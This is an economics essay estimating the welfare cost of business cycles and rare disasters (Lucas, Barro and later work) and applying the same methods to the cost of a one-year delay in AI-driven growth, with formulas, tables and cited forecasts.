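Barlevy added up the costs of individual risk, lower average consumption and slower growth, and reached a total of more than 10 percent of consumption. Well over half of the total comes from his own uncertain estimate of the effect on growth. He also warned that a high cost does not prove that governments should do more to reduce fluctuations. When oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, for example, production became more expensive, and policy could not have changed that.

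All these estimates use data from economies that governments were already trying to stabilize. In a 2023 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles Unveiled*, Barros, Gomes and Luduvice tried to estimate how large fluctuations would have been without these efforts. They treat observed consumption as a mixture of two unobserved paths, one perfectly smooth and one without any stabilization policy. The weight on the smooth path, θ, measures how much policy has smoothed consumption.

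To estimate θ, they compare American consumption before and after 1947. The standard deviation of yearly growth was 4.6 percent from 1835 to 1946 and 1.8 percent from 1947 to 2019. They assume that the standard deviation would have been the same in both periods without policy, and that policy before 1947 removed 20 percent of each shock. These assumptions imply that policy since then has removed about 69 percent, because 1 − 0.8 × 1.8/4.6 = 0.69. The next table shows their estimates of the welfare cost as a percentage of consumption, with γ = 2.5 and three assumptions about how long shocks last. The middle column is the gain from existing policy. The last two columns don't quite add up to the first because the effects multiply.

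| Type of shock | Total cost without policy | Gain from existing policy | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades within a year | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Permanent | 6.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Permanent, with growth partly carrying over to the next year | 11.1 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

Barros and colleagues prefer the last row because it fits the data best. The remaining cost in that row is 1.8 percent, far above Lucas's 0.05 percent, mainly because they assume that shocks last. Their higher γ doesn't explain the difference, because the remaining cost would be 2.45 percent with γ = 1.

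Their figure for the gain from existing policy is less secure because they attribute the entire fall in volatility after 1947 to policy. They acknowledge that the economy also changed in other ways, such as the shift from farming to services, and that some of the earlier volatility may reflect poor records. They also let θ vary from year to year after 1947 and found values of roughly 65 to 77 percent, but this check uses the same assumptions about the earlier period, so it can't test whether policy caused the original drop. The earlier period also includes the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, so some of the 11 percent is the cost of disasters, which Lucas's calculation for the postwar years leaves out.

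### What people say they would pay

All of these calculations infer how much people dislike fluctuations from a model or from market prices. For *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?* (2025), Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues instead surveyed households in the United States, South Korea and eleven euro-area countries in mid-2024. They described the ups and downs of each respondent's own economy and asked what percentage of their spending they would give up for steady growth at the historical average.

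The average answer was 6.1 percent, more than a hundred times Lucas's estimate. It ranged from 3.6 percent in the Netherlands to 7.9 percent in South Korea. Only about one person in ten would give up nothing. People tend to promise more in surveys than they pay, so Georgarakos and colleagues reduce the average to about 4 percent. When they asked Americans in August 2025 to name a monthly fee instead, the average was $193, also about 4 percent of a typical household's spending.

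As one would expect, survey respondents offered more if they lived in a country with a volatile history, felt unsure about their future spending, or expected a downturn to affect them personally. The survey is good evidence that the public regards recessions as costly, and that people more exposed to them care more.

The exact percentage is less informative, since about 45 percent of the answers were multiples of five, which suggests that many people were guessing. The relationship across countries also implies that people would still offer about 2 percent in a country with no volatility. Lucas's formula would need a γ of about 30 to reproduce the link between uncertainty and willingness to pay, whereas people's answers to questions about gambles suggest a γ of about 4.

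Many respondents were also valuing something other than their own smoother consumption. In the 2025 survey, Americans offered 6.4 percent of their spending to stabilize the economy for everyone, and 5.8 percent to stabilize it for every household except their own. Asked why business cycles are a problem, people most often chose the difficulty of affording food and other necessities, followed by rapidly rising prices and harm to friends and family. Lucas asked what people would pay for steadier consumption with the same average. People who associate recessions with families going short of food are probably imagining a policy that prevents the bad years and keeps the good ones, which would also raise average consumption.

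## Barro's calculation: why a small chance of collapse is worth a lot

To explain why shares earn so much more than bonds, Tallarini assumed that people are extremely averse to small risks. People may instead have fairly ordinary attitudes to risk but face much larger risks than those in the postwar record.

The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had set out the problem in 1985 and named it the equity premium puzzle. In American data from 1889 to 1978, shares returned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation and Treasury bills 0.80 percent, a gap of 6.18 percentage points. Their main model used CRRA utility, values of γ up to 10, and consumption growth as variable as in the data. The largest gap it could produce alongside a realistic return on bills was 0.35 points.

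Their model had only good years and poor years. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a small chance of a crash. In one of his examples, output has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling by half. Shares would lose value in a crash, just when people needed money most, so investors would hold them only if the average return was very high. With γ at about 6.7, Rietz could match both the high return on shares and the low return on bills. If the chance of a crash was 3 in 1,000, a γ of 5.3 was enough. On this view, American shareholders were rewarded for bearing the risk of a crash that happened not to occur.

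Mehra and Prescott replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, in *The equity risk premium* (1988), that they did not consider Rietz's explanation a solution. Barro later attributed the general scepticism to a belief that crashes as large and frequent as Rietz needed had no historical basis. Real consumption per person in the United States fell by 22 percent in the Great Depression, far less than the half Rietz had assumed. When Rietz tried a crash of one quarter instead, he needed a probability of around 1 percent a year and a γ above 8.

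### Sixty disasters in a century

In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) looked for evidence outside the United States. He used Angus Maddison's historical estimates of output for 35 countries (twenty in the OECD, eight in Latin America and seven in Asia). He counted 60 falls in output per person of at least 15 percent over consecutive years in the twentieth century. Sixty disasters in 35 countries over 100 years is a probability of 1.7 percent per country per year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

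| Episode | Number of disasters | Average fall (%) | Largest fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War I | 13 | 25 | 35 (Austria, Finland) |
| Great Depression | 16 | 24 | 36 (Uruguay) |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 23 | 31 (Spain) |
| World War II | 18 | 42 | 64 (Germany, Greece) |
| Depressions after World War II | 11 | 20 | 30 (Peru) |

Barro counted each war or depression once, however long it lasted, so the 1.7 percent is the chance of entering a disaster, not the share of years spent in one. He left out five falls in output that followed the end of a war. American output per person, for example, fell by 28 percent between 1944 and 1947 because the government stopped buying weapons, but consumer spending did not fall. The 15 percent threshold is arbitrary, but lowering it to 10 percent makes little difference to the predicted returns because the 21 falls it adds are small.

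### Why the worst cases dominate

With CRRA utility, a person whose consumption falls by a fraction b has (1−b)^(1−γ) times as much utility as before. Utility is negative when γ is above 1, so a larger multiple means a worse outcome. Measured in years of consumption at its level before the fall, with each dollar counted at what it was worth then, the loss from one year at the lower level is

[(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1]/(γ−1), or −log(1−b) when γ = 1.

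| Fall in consumption | Loss with γ = 1 | Loss with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 4.88 |

A 60 percent fall takes away three times as many dollars as a 20 percent fall. The larger fall is about four times as bad with γ = 1, and about fifteen times as bad with γ = 4, because the last dollars lost would have paid for things people can hardly do without.

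The average size of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to its average harm. With γ = 4, the average loss is 1.02 for the actual mixture of sizes, but it would be 0.60 if all sixty disasters had been falls of 29 percent. Barro (2006) notes in *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty* that a uniform fall of about 40 percent would give roughly the same results as the historical mixture. He leaves out sudden windfalls of the same size, which matter much less to people this averse to risk.

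### From the risk to a share of output

In Barro's model, people consume everything the economy produces, and output Y changes from one year to the next according to

log Y_(t+1) = log Y_t + g − σ²/2 + u_(t+1) + v_(t+1).

Here g is growth without disasters, 2.5 percent a year. The term u is an ordinary shock with a standard deviation σ of 2 percent. The term v is zero in most years, but with probability p = 1.7 percent it equals log(1−b) and output drops by the fraction b. Each year's growth starts from the previous year's output, so the effects of both shocks are permanent. Disasters lower average growth by about 0.5 percentage points (p times their average size), to 2.0 percent.

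Barro uses Epstein-Zin preferences because CRRA utility with a γ of 4 would imply that greater risk raises share prices. He sets γ at 4 to match the return on shares, and θ at 0.5 based on Jonathan Gruber's estimate of how people respond to taxes on interest. He sets the discount rate ρ at 5.2 percent so that a safe asset would return 1 percent a year, about what government bills have paid.

Rearranging his formulas shows that people care about risk-adjusted growth, the steady and certain growth rate that would make them as well off as the risky one:

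average growth − ½γσ² − p × (average loss − average fall).

Ordinary shocks subtract ½ × 4 × 0.02², or 0.08 percentage points, from the average growth rate of 2.0 percent. Disasters subtract 0.017 × (1.02 − 0.29), or 1.24 points. The 0.29 is the average fall in a disaster. It is subtracted because the 2.0 percent already allows for it, so the 1.24 points measure the effect of risk alone. Someone facing these risks with average growth of 2.0 percent is therefore only as well off as someone with guaranteed growth of 0.68 percent.

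The last step converts growth into a share of output. Let V be the price of a claim to all of the economy's future consumption, divided by this year's consumption. Investors call this the price-dividend ratio. In Barro's model,

1/V = ρ − (1−θ) × risk-adjusted growth,

which comes to 5.2 − 0.5 × 0.68 = 4.86 percent. V is therefore a little over 20, and Barro's unrounded figure is 20.7. It has the same function as the average wait in Lucas's growth calculation, so an extra 0.1 points of growth is worth about 2.1 percent of output every year.

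If Y is current output and Y* is the lower output people would accept in exchange for some improvement, then Y*/Y = (V/V*)^(1/(1−θ)), where V and V* are the price-dividend ratios before and after the improvement. Ending disasters while keeping average growth at 2.0 percent raises risk-adjusted growth to 1.92 percent and lowers 1/V from 4.86 to 4.24 percent. With θ at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and (4.24/4.86)² is 0.76, so people would give up 24 percent of output every year to end disasters. The same method gives 1.6 percent for ending ordinary fluctuations.

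Preventing disasters would also raise average growth from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. With this extra growth included, Barro finds that people would give up 32.5 percent of output. The 24 percent figure is closer to Lucas's experiment, and the 32.5 percent figure is closer to Cohen's. Letting people save more once disasters are gone raises the 32.5 percent to 35.7 percent.

These numbers do not match the abstract of the same 2007 paper, which gives up to 20 percent for disasters and around 1.5 percent for ordinary fluctuations. The abstract's figures are much closer to those in Barro's first version, from December 2006, which used CRRA utility and found 16.7 percent for disasters, or 20.9 percent with the growth effect, and 1.5 percent for fluctuations. Barro probably kept the abstract's old wording when he changed the model.

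These figures are for removing the danger completely, which no government could do. In the model, cutting the yearly probability by a tenth, from 1.7 to 1.53 percent, would still be worth roughly 2.6 percent of output a year, more than eliminating every ordinary fluctuation.

### How the answer depends on γ and θ

The table gives Barro's results for other preferences, with average growth held fixed. The equity premium is the model's return on shares minus its return on safe assets. Barro puts the actual premium at 4 to 6 percentage points.

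| γ | Ending disasters, θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 4 | Ending ordinary fluctuations, θ = 0.5 | Equity premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.7% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 17.3% | 1.65% | 5.9 |
| 3.5 | 16.5% | 16.1% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 1.30% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 9.9% | 1.12% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 0.74% | 0.3 |

Lowering γ from 4 to 3, which is well within the range that economists use, halves the cost of disasters. Barro favors disregarding values below 3.5 because the model then fails to explain the return on shares.

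Attitudes to timing seem to matter little partly because Barro adjusts the discount rate in every row to keep the return on safe assets plausible. In the 2006 version he also tried holding the discount rate at 3 percent. With γ at 4, lowering θ from 4 to 1 then raised the value of ending disasters, including the growth effect, from 20.9 to 43.7 percent of output. A lower θ makes people more willing to wait for consumption that will arrive when they are richer, so they put more weight on losses far in the future.

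This also explains an odd result under CRRA utility, where γ and θ must move together. When Barro lowered both from 4 to 1, the value of ending disasters fell only from 20.9 to 18.6 percent, because people minded each disaster less but cared more about its distant consequences.

### Permanence, size and risk aversion

Barro's model differs from Lucas's main calculation in three ways: shocks are permanent, some of them are enormous, and people are more averse to risk. The next table separates the effects of these differences. The figures for permanent shocks are Barro's, with θ at 0.5. The figures for one-year shocks come from applying Lucas's method to the same shocks, assuming that consumption always returns to its trend a year later.

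| Cost as % of consumption | One-year shocks, γ = 1 | One-year shocks, γ = 4 | Permanent shocks, γ = 1 | Permanent shocks, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fluctuations | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 1.65 |
| Disasters | 0.13 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 24.0 |

The top left figure is lower than Lucas's 0.05 percent because it is based on yearly shocks instead of the whole gap from trend. Barro's cost of 24 percent is about 1,200 times the top left figure.

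Permanence has the largest effect, multiplying the cost by 20 to 37 depending on the other assumptions. Replacing ordinary fluctuations with disasters multiplies the cost by 6 when γ = 1 and by about 15 when γ = 4. Raising γ from 1 to 4 multiplies it by 2 to 9, with the largest increases for disasters.

If disasters lasted only a year, the risk of them would cost about 1.2 percent of consumption even with γ at 4, which is less than Barro's figure for permanent ordinary shocks. The cost of disaster risk therefore depends heavily on whether countries recover.

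### How much countries recover

Barro tested his assumption that shocks to output never fade by comparing the variance of growth over one year and over twenty. If shocks never fade, the twenty-year variance should be twenty times the one-year variance, and if they do fade, it should be less. Across 19 OECD countries, the median ratio was exactly twenty. The United States was the main exception, at about eight, because its output, unlike that of most countries, returned roughly to its old trend after the Depression and World War II.

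This test combines disasters with everything else that affects growth. Barro later co-wrote a study that looked at disasters directly, *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010). It used records of consumer spending in 24 countries, starting between 1890 and 1914, and estimated from the data when each disaster began and ended and how much consumption recovered. On average, consumption fell by about 30 percent over six years, and about half of the fall was then reversed, leaving a lasting loss of about 15 percent.

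Harm rises so steeply with the size of a fall that halving the permanent part reduces the harm by much more than half. If each of Barro's sixty falls were half as large and the rest of his baseline stayed the same, the value of ending disasters would drop from 24 percent to about 3 percent. This estimate is too low because it ignores the years before the recovery, when people are poorest and each dollar is worth the most to them.

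Nakamura and colleagues compared the equity premium across models with the same preferences. Their model produced a premium ten times as large as a model without disasters did, and a tenth as large as one with sudden, permanent disasters. They conclude that the welfare cost of fluctuations is also well above what Lucas's approach gives and well below Barro's. To match actual share returns, they needed a γ of 6.4, which would raise the cost of each disaster and offset some of the reduction.

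Their sample consists largely of the two world wars and the Great Depression, and countries may recover less well from other disasters. They cite work by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena on 190 countries between 1960 and 2001, which found that output partly recovered after civil wars but did not recover after financial crises or political upheavals. Barro's assumption that losses are permanent may therefore be reasonable for some disasters, but it is too pessimistic for the wars that make up much of his data.

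### One war, thirty-five countries

Barro's estimate applies the same 1.7 percent risk and the same range of falls to every country. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that disasters are equally likely, large and persistent in all countries and at all times. They call this a strong assumption but need it because no single country has had enough disasters to study on its own.

Barro's data give some support to the assumption that all countries face the same disaster risk. If that risk were 1.7 percent a year, about six of the 35 countries would be expected to get through the century without a disaster by luck alone. Five did: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia and India. A clean record over a hundred years is therefore weak evidence that a country is safe. But this check covers only how often disasters happen, not whether a disaster in Switzerland would be as bad as the one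 in Germany.

The size of the falls is a more serious problem. All ten disasters of 45 percent or more took place during World War II, and with γ = 4 that war accounts for about 70 percent of the total loss in the sample. Without those ten cases, Barro's formula would give a cost of about 7 percent of output instead of 24. The sixty disasters are also far from independent. Barro mentions that one could count just three global shocks in the century, the two world wars and the Depression. A probability estimated from three events is very uncertain, and the chance of another world war may be quite different today.

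The wartime figures are also among the least reliable. Maddison had no data for Malaysia from 1941 to 1945 or for the Philippines from 1943 to 1946, and Nakamura and colleagues object that he tended to fill such gaps by interpolation. They report that the newer consumer spending data Barro assembled with José Ursúa still gave a γ of roughly 4 under Barro's original assumptions.

It is still reasonable to include World War II, because it is the worst case on record and a calculation about rare disasters should give the most weight to the worst ones. Barro's figures also count only lost consumption. He points out that including deaths, injuries and disease would raise the estimated welfare cost of wars and epidemics.

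### What share prices can show

Barro argues for a γ of about 4 on the grounds that a model is unlikely to measure the welfare cost of risk correctly if it cannot explain the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. This is a good reason to doubt calculations that leave out disasters, but a weaker reason to accept the 24 percent estimate, because the high return on shares may have other causes. Lucas thought it probably has. If so, γ could be lower. With γ = 1, Barro's model gives 4.6 percent, still about ninety times Lucas's estimate for ordinary business cycles.

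Barro's argument also depends on treating a fall spread over several years as a single sudden drop. George Constantinides, Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh have criticised this, and Julliard and Ghosh reached very different conclusions when they used yearly changes in consumption. In the model of Nakamura and colleagues, share prices crash when a disaster begins, but consumption reaches its lowest point years later. Investors therefore ask for a smaller reward for holding shares than they would if both happened at once. Observed prices can't easily settle the matter, because records are poorest for the disaster years. For example, the French stock market closed in 1940 and 1941, and the Nazi government controlled share prices from 1943.

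Alvarez and Jermann tried to estimate the welfare cost directly from asset prices, without choosing a γ. Barro argues in his 2006 paper on welfare costs that this doesn't work. The method requires the price of an imaginary asset that pays out trend consumption forever without risk. Safe assets have returned about 1 percent a year while consumption per person has grown at about 2 percent, so the payments would grow faster than investors discount them and the price would be infinite. The price of shares in a world without disasters can't be observed either, so it has to come from a model, which requires choosing a γ.

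Later studies with more data have produced different values of γ. In *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* (2016), Barro and Jin studied consumption in 42 economies and also allowed for slow changes in long-run growth and volatility. They needed a γ of around 6 to match the equity premium, and disasters still explained most of that premium. Nakamura and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Barro and Jin used a different statistical distribution for disaster sizes and needed a γ of only about 3.

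### Small disasters in ordinary recessions

*Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2024) avoids the problem of wars by studying peacetime in advanced economies since 1870. It finds that many ordinary business cycles are lopsided like Barro's disasters, with sharp falls but no equally sharp rises to offset them. Its simulations allow for these "mini-disasters" to be more severe when a recession comes with a financial crisis. On average, households would give up about 15 percent of consumption to avoid mini-disasters, even with low risk aversion and in data from after World War II.

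This is about 300 times Lucas's estimate, mainly because removing shocks that are negative on average raises average growth, a first-order gain, and not because of a stronger dislike of risk. By Lucas's growth formula with a 5 percent discount rate, people would give up 15 percent of consumption for about 0.8 extra percentage points of growth a year. The estimate is therefore comparable to Barro's 32.5 percent, which includes the growth effect, rather than to his 24 percent. It also depends on growth between recessions being just as fast if the recessions never happened. If some downturns correct earlier excesses, the gain from preventing them would be smaller.

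## What a delay costs, measured in two ways

Lucas and Barro could take the size of their shocks from historical records. No such record exists for a delayed AI transition, so the figures here illustrate the welfare cost of a delay under stated assumptions and are not a forecast. In the illustration, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent a year with it, starting either today or, if AI is delayed, one year from now. Jones (2025), in *A.I. & Economic Growth*, also assumes 10 percent growth if nothing goes wrong, but weighs it against a small one-time chance that AI kills everyone. Here there is no such risk on either path, and the discount rate is 2 percent.

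### Deriving the cost

Write g0 for growth without AI, g1 for growth with it, and D for the length of the delay in years. While the delay lasts, the logarithm of consumption falls behind the undelayed path at the rate g1 − g0. Once AI arrives, both paths grow equally fast and the gap stays at (g1 − g0)D for good. With log utility, the gap is also the utility people miss each year. Adding it up over an endless future, with a weight of e^(−ρt) on each date, gives a total loss of

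(g1 − g0)(1 − e^(−ρD))/ρ².

Raising consumption by λ at every date adds log(1+λ)/ρ. Setting the two equal,

log(1+λ) = (g1 − g0)(1 − e^(−ρD))/ρ.

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.08 × 0.99 = 0.079, so λ, the whole-path measure, is 8.2 percent. People who waited a year for AI would need 8.2 percent more consumption at every date to be as well off as people who didn't wait.

The present-consumption measure is the total loss, 0.079/0.02, or 3.96 years of today's consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $158,000. This figure is calculated at the marginal utility of today's consumption. A single payment of $158,000 would not make up the loss, because the later dollars would add less utility than the first.

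For other values of γ, the calculation needs the rate at which 1 percent of consumption loses value as time passes. That rate is ρ + (γ−1)g, the same expression that divides the gain in the general version of Lucas's growth formula. Call it a0 when growth is g0 and a1 when growth is g1. The whole-path measure solves

(1+λ)^(γ−1) = 1 + (γ−1)(g1 − g0)(1 − e^(−a0·D))/a0,

and the present-consumption measure is

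(g1 − g0)(1 − e^(−a0·D))/(a0·a1).

For a delay of about a year, the two measures are close to (g1 − g0)D and (g1 − g0)D/a1. Only the second depends on γ, through a1, which rises from 2 percent with log utility to 12 percent with γ = 2 and 32 percent with γ = 4.

The simplest recoverable postponement is a one-time jump. AI multiplies consumption by M, and growth is 2 percent before and after. A delay then costs people the higher level for D years and nothing afterwards. With log utility, log(1+λ) = log M × (1 − e^(−ρD)), and for other values of γ,

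(1+λ)^(γ−1) = 1 + (M^(γ−1) − 1)(1 − e^(−a0·D)).

The table gives the cost of a one-year delay for the endless boost, a tenfold jump, and the twenty-year boost from the first section. The twenty-year boost is also recoverable, but it builds up gradually.

| What arrives a year late | Measure | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth for ever | Whole-path | 8.2% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
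| | Present-consumption | 3.96 years | 0.65 years | 0.24 years |
| 10 percent growth for twenty years | Whole-path | 2.6% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| | Present-consumption | 1.31 years | 0.59 years | 0.24 years |
| Tenfold jump in consumption | Whole-path | 4.7% | 35% | 327% |
| | Present-consumption | 2.28 years | 0.88 years | 0.32 years |

### Why stronger curvature can raise the cost

A higher γ always lowers the welfare cost of the delay when that cost is measured in years of today's consumption. A higher γ slightly lowers the cost of losing the endless boost, but makes the cost of losing the tenfold jump about seventy times larger, when both are measured as a percentage of consumption at all dates.

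The whole-path measure sets compensation at the same percentage of consumption at every date, however rich people are by then. After a tenfold jump in consumption with γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth one ten-thousandth of what it was worth before. A top-up of 327 percent adds about three times today's consumption during the year of waiting, and more than thirty times today's consumption in every year after that. The later top-ups are nearly worthless because people are already close to the ceiling on utility, so about 99 percent of the benefit comes from the year of waiting. The percentage therefore has to be high enough for that one year's top-up to offset almost all of the loss from the delay.

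With log utility, 1 percent more consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people. Compensation after the jump is therefore worth as much as compensation before it, apart from discounting, and 4.7 percent is enough.

With γ = 4, people who could have the tenfold jump at once would give up 77 percent of their new, higher consumption forever to avoid waiting a year for it. They would still consume more than twice what they consume today, and the loss they avoid is worth less than four months of today's consumption, so the 77 percent doesn't show that the delay is far worse than Barro's disasters.

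Growiec and Prettner have a similar problem when they calculate how much consumption people in a world of safe, abundant AI would give up to remove the risk of extinction. They report results only for log utility. At higher curvature, the planner in their model either refuses to build the AI or would give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. Part of the reason is that people in such a world hardly need the consumption they would give up.

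The endless boost shows no such reversal because a one-year delay leaves people about 8 percent poorer at every date after the first year. The loss and the compensation fall on the same dates in nearly the same proportions, so changing γ has little effect.

Diminishing utility therefore makes the loss from delay small only under the present-consumption measure. That measure suits decisions about what to spend or give up now, such as how much today's voters should sacrifice to avoid a pause. A comparison with Lucas and Barro requires the whole-path measure, because they used it.

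The discount rate also affects the two measures differently. With log utility, cutting ρ from 2 to 1 percent doubles the present cost of delaying the endless boost, from 4 to 8 years, but leaves the whole-path figure at about 8 percent. For the tenfold jump, the present cost stays at 2.3 years, but the whole-path figure halves because the loss from one bad year is spread over a longer effective future.

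Recovery matters much less at high curvature. With log utility, the welfare cost of delaying the endless boost is three times that of delaying the twenty-year boost. With γ = 2 the difference is about a tenth, and with γ = 4 it is too small to show after rounding. After twenty years of 10 percent growth, people are more than seven times as rich as today, and with strong curvature a loss at that level barely reduces their welfare.

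Doubling the length of a delay less than doubles its cost. Never getting the endless boost would cost 200 years of today's consumption with γ = 1, about 17 with γ = 2 and about 3 with γ = 4. A ten-year delay loses 18, 33 and 55 percent of those totals, respectively. Someone with a high γ places a low value on AI-driven growth as a whole, but most of that value comes from the first years, which a delay removes.

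### Set against business cycles and disasters

Under log utility, Lucas's estimate of the welfare cost of all postwar fluctuations, 0.05 percent, equals the cost of delaying the endless boost by about two days. If AI added one percentage point to growth instead of eight, it would equal the cost of an 18-day delay. With γ = 4, fluctuations cost more and the delay costs slightly less, so the equivalent delay rises from two days to nine.

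Barro's figures correspond to much longer delays. He estimates that ending disasters would be worth 4.6 percent of output when γ and θ are both 1, about the same as avoiding a seven-month delay. With γ at 4 and θ still at 1, so that people strongly dislike risk but treat timing as they would under log utility, the figure is 22.6 percent, equivalent to a delay of about three years and four months. These conversions are rough, since Barro chose his discount rates to fit the return on safe assets. Even so, the loss from a one-year delay is far larger than the loss from ordinary business cycles and within the range of Barro's estimates for disasters, provided that AI permanently raises growth by eight percentage points.

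### How much growth AI might add

The measured effect of AI on the economy is small so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These estimates cover the effect of spending on AI, not of using it. Furman sees early signs of higher productivity, but he calls them debatable and leaves them out of his estimate.

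Most economists expect moderate gains. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with official long-run forecasts of around 1.7 percent. Economists expected 3.5 percent growth if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and the extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

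Formal projections vary more widely. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model of less than 0.04 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in the long run, and an OECD estimate from the same year of 0.4 to 1.3 points over a decade in the countries most exposed to AI.

The low figures partly reflect bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so output depends mostly on the tasks people still do slowly. If machines became infinitely productive at the cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, GDP in their model would jump once, by only about 18 percent. With log utility, the formula above implies that delaying that jump by a year would cost 0.3 percent of consumption at all dates, or about two months of today's consumption.

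Jones and Tonetti also simulate two growth paths. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Delaying either path by a year lowers income at any later date by roughly the percentage that AI is adding to annual growth at that date. This loss is never more than about half a percent before 2075 in the slow simulation, but it is close to 8 percent by 2040 in the fast one.

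In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They hold this view even though they say an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They contrast it with forecasts from people close to the industry, including 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) reports that American GDP in 2030 is about 30 percent higher in this scenario than in the company's modest one.

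The next table applies the formula for a permanent level loss to this range. In each row, the growth rate is assumed to start immediately and last forever, which is more than most of the forecasters claim.

| Growth with AI | Whole-path, γ = 1 | Present, γ = 1 (years) | Present, γ = 2 (years) | Present, γ = 4 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04% (Penn Wharton) | 0.04% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3.5% (economists, rapid progress) | 1.5% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
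| 5% (top of Moll and Imas's baseline) | 3.0% | 1.49 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10% (Jones's thought experiment) | 8.2% | 3.96 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 30% (Aschenbrenner) | 32% | 13.9 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

A year's delay costs slightly less than Lucas's business cycles at the lowest estimate and more than Barro's disasters at the highest. With log utility, the disagreement between Moll and Imas and Aschenbrenner changes the present cost ninefold. With γ = 4, the same disagreement less than doubles it, because the extra growth goes to people who already have most of the utility that growth can give them.

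The cost of a delay is also lower when the boost is due to start later. If the 10 percent growth were due to begin ten years from now, the present cost of a one-year delay would be 18 percent lower with γ = 1 and 55 percent lower with γ = 4.

More evidence about what AI can do may not narrow the range much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) traces the dispute to different starting beliefs, and notes that the two sides still disagreed widely even when they had incentives to find common ground.

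### The compounding argument against pauses

One argument against slowing AI down does not depend on explosive growth. Clancy estimates the value of a single year in which the American economy grows by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent. GDP per person is about $90,000, so the extra growth adds about $90 per person each year. Over the 25 working years that the average American has left, and across 340 million people, that adds up to $765 billion. He assumes that medical progress speeds up in the same proportion, which adds 1.8 days to each life. At the government's lowest value for a year of life, $282,000, those days are worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion.

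Krier (2026), in a post republished by the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, applied this to proposals for pausing AI. He pointed to the value that a pause would forgo over time, the absolute poverty that would persist and the deaths from delayed medical advances. He allowed that a delay might sometimes be worth considering, but thought the evidence for it should meet a high standard.

Clancy's gain is a permanent level loss with the sign reversed, so both measures apply to it. The income part is worth 0.1 percent of consumption at all dates, about twice Lucas's estimate for business cycles, which he considered trivially small. By Clancy's method, Lucas's 0.05 percent would come to about $380 billion. The trillion dollars is large because the American economy is large and the sum covers many years. We need the percentage to show that a gain is important compared with other things a government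 could do.

The gain is 0.05 years of today's consumption with log utility, 0.025 with γ = 2 and 0.0125 with γ = 4. Multiplying these by American GDP gives about $1.5 trillion, $765 billion and $380 billion. Clancy's shortcut of counting 25 years without discounting gives exactly the γ = 2 answer, because 1 divided by ρ + g is also 25 when both are 2 percent. His figure is reasonable for a small change in an economy growing at 2 percent.

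Clancy's method is less reliable when scaled up to AI. An eight-point boost that arrives a year late is 80 times the size of his example, so his method would put the lost income at about $61 trillion. The formula for the endless boost gives $121 trillion with log utility, $20 trillion with γ = 2 and $7 trillion with γ = 4. His method therefore gives about half the right answer with log utility and more than eight times the right answer with γ = 4.

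After a one-year delay, the income gap grows in dollars as fast as the economy does, but it stays constant as a percentage of income. Faster growth widens the dollar gap more quickly, but it also makes people richer sooner, so each lost dollar matters less to them. With log utility, these two effects cancel, and the gap does equal harm in every later year. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, the harm halves about every seven years, even before discounting. With γ = 4, it halves in a little over two years.

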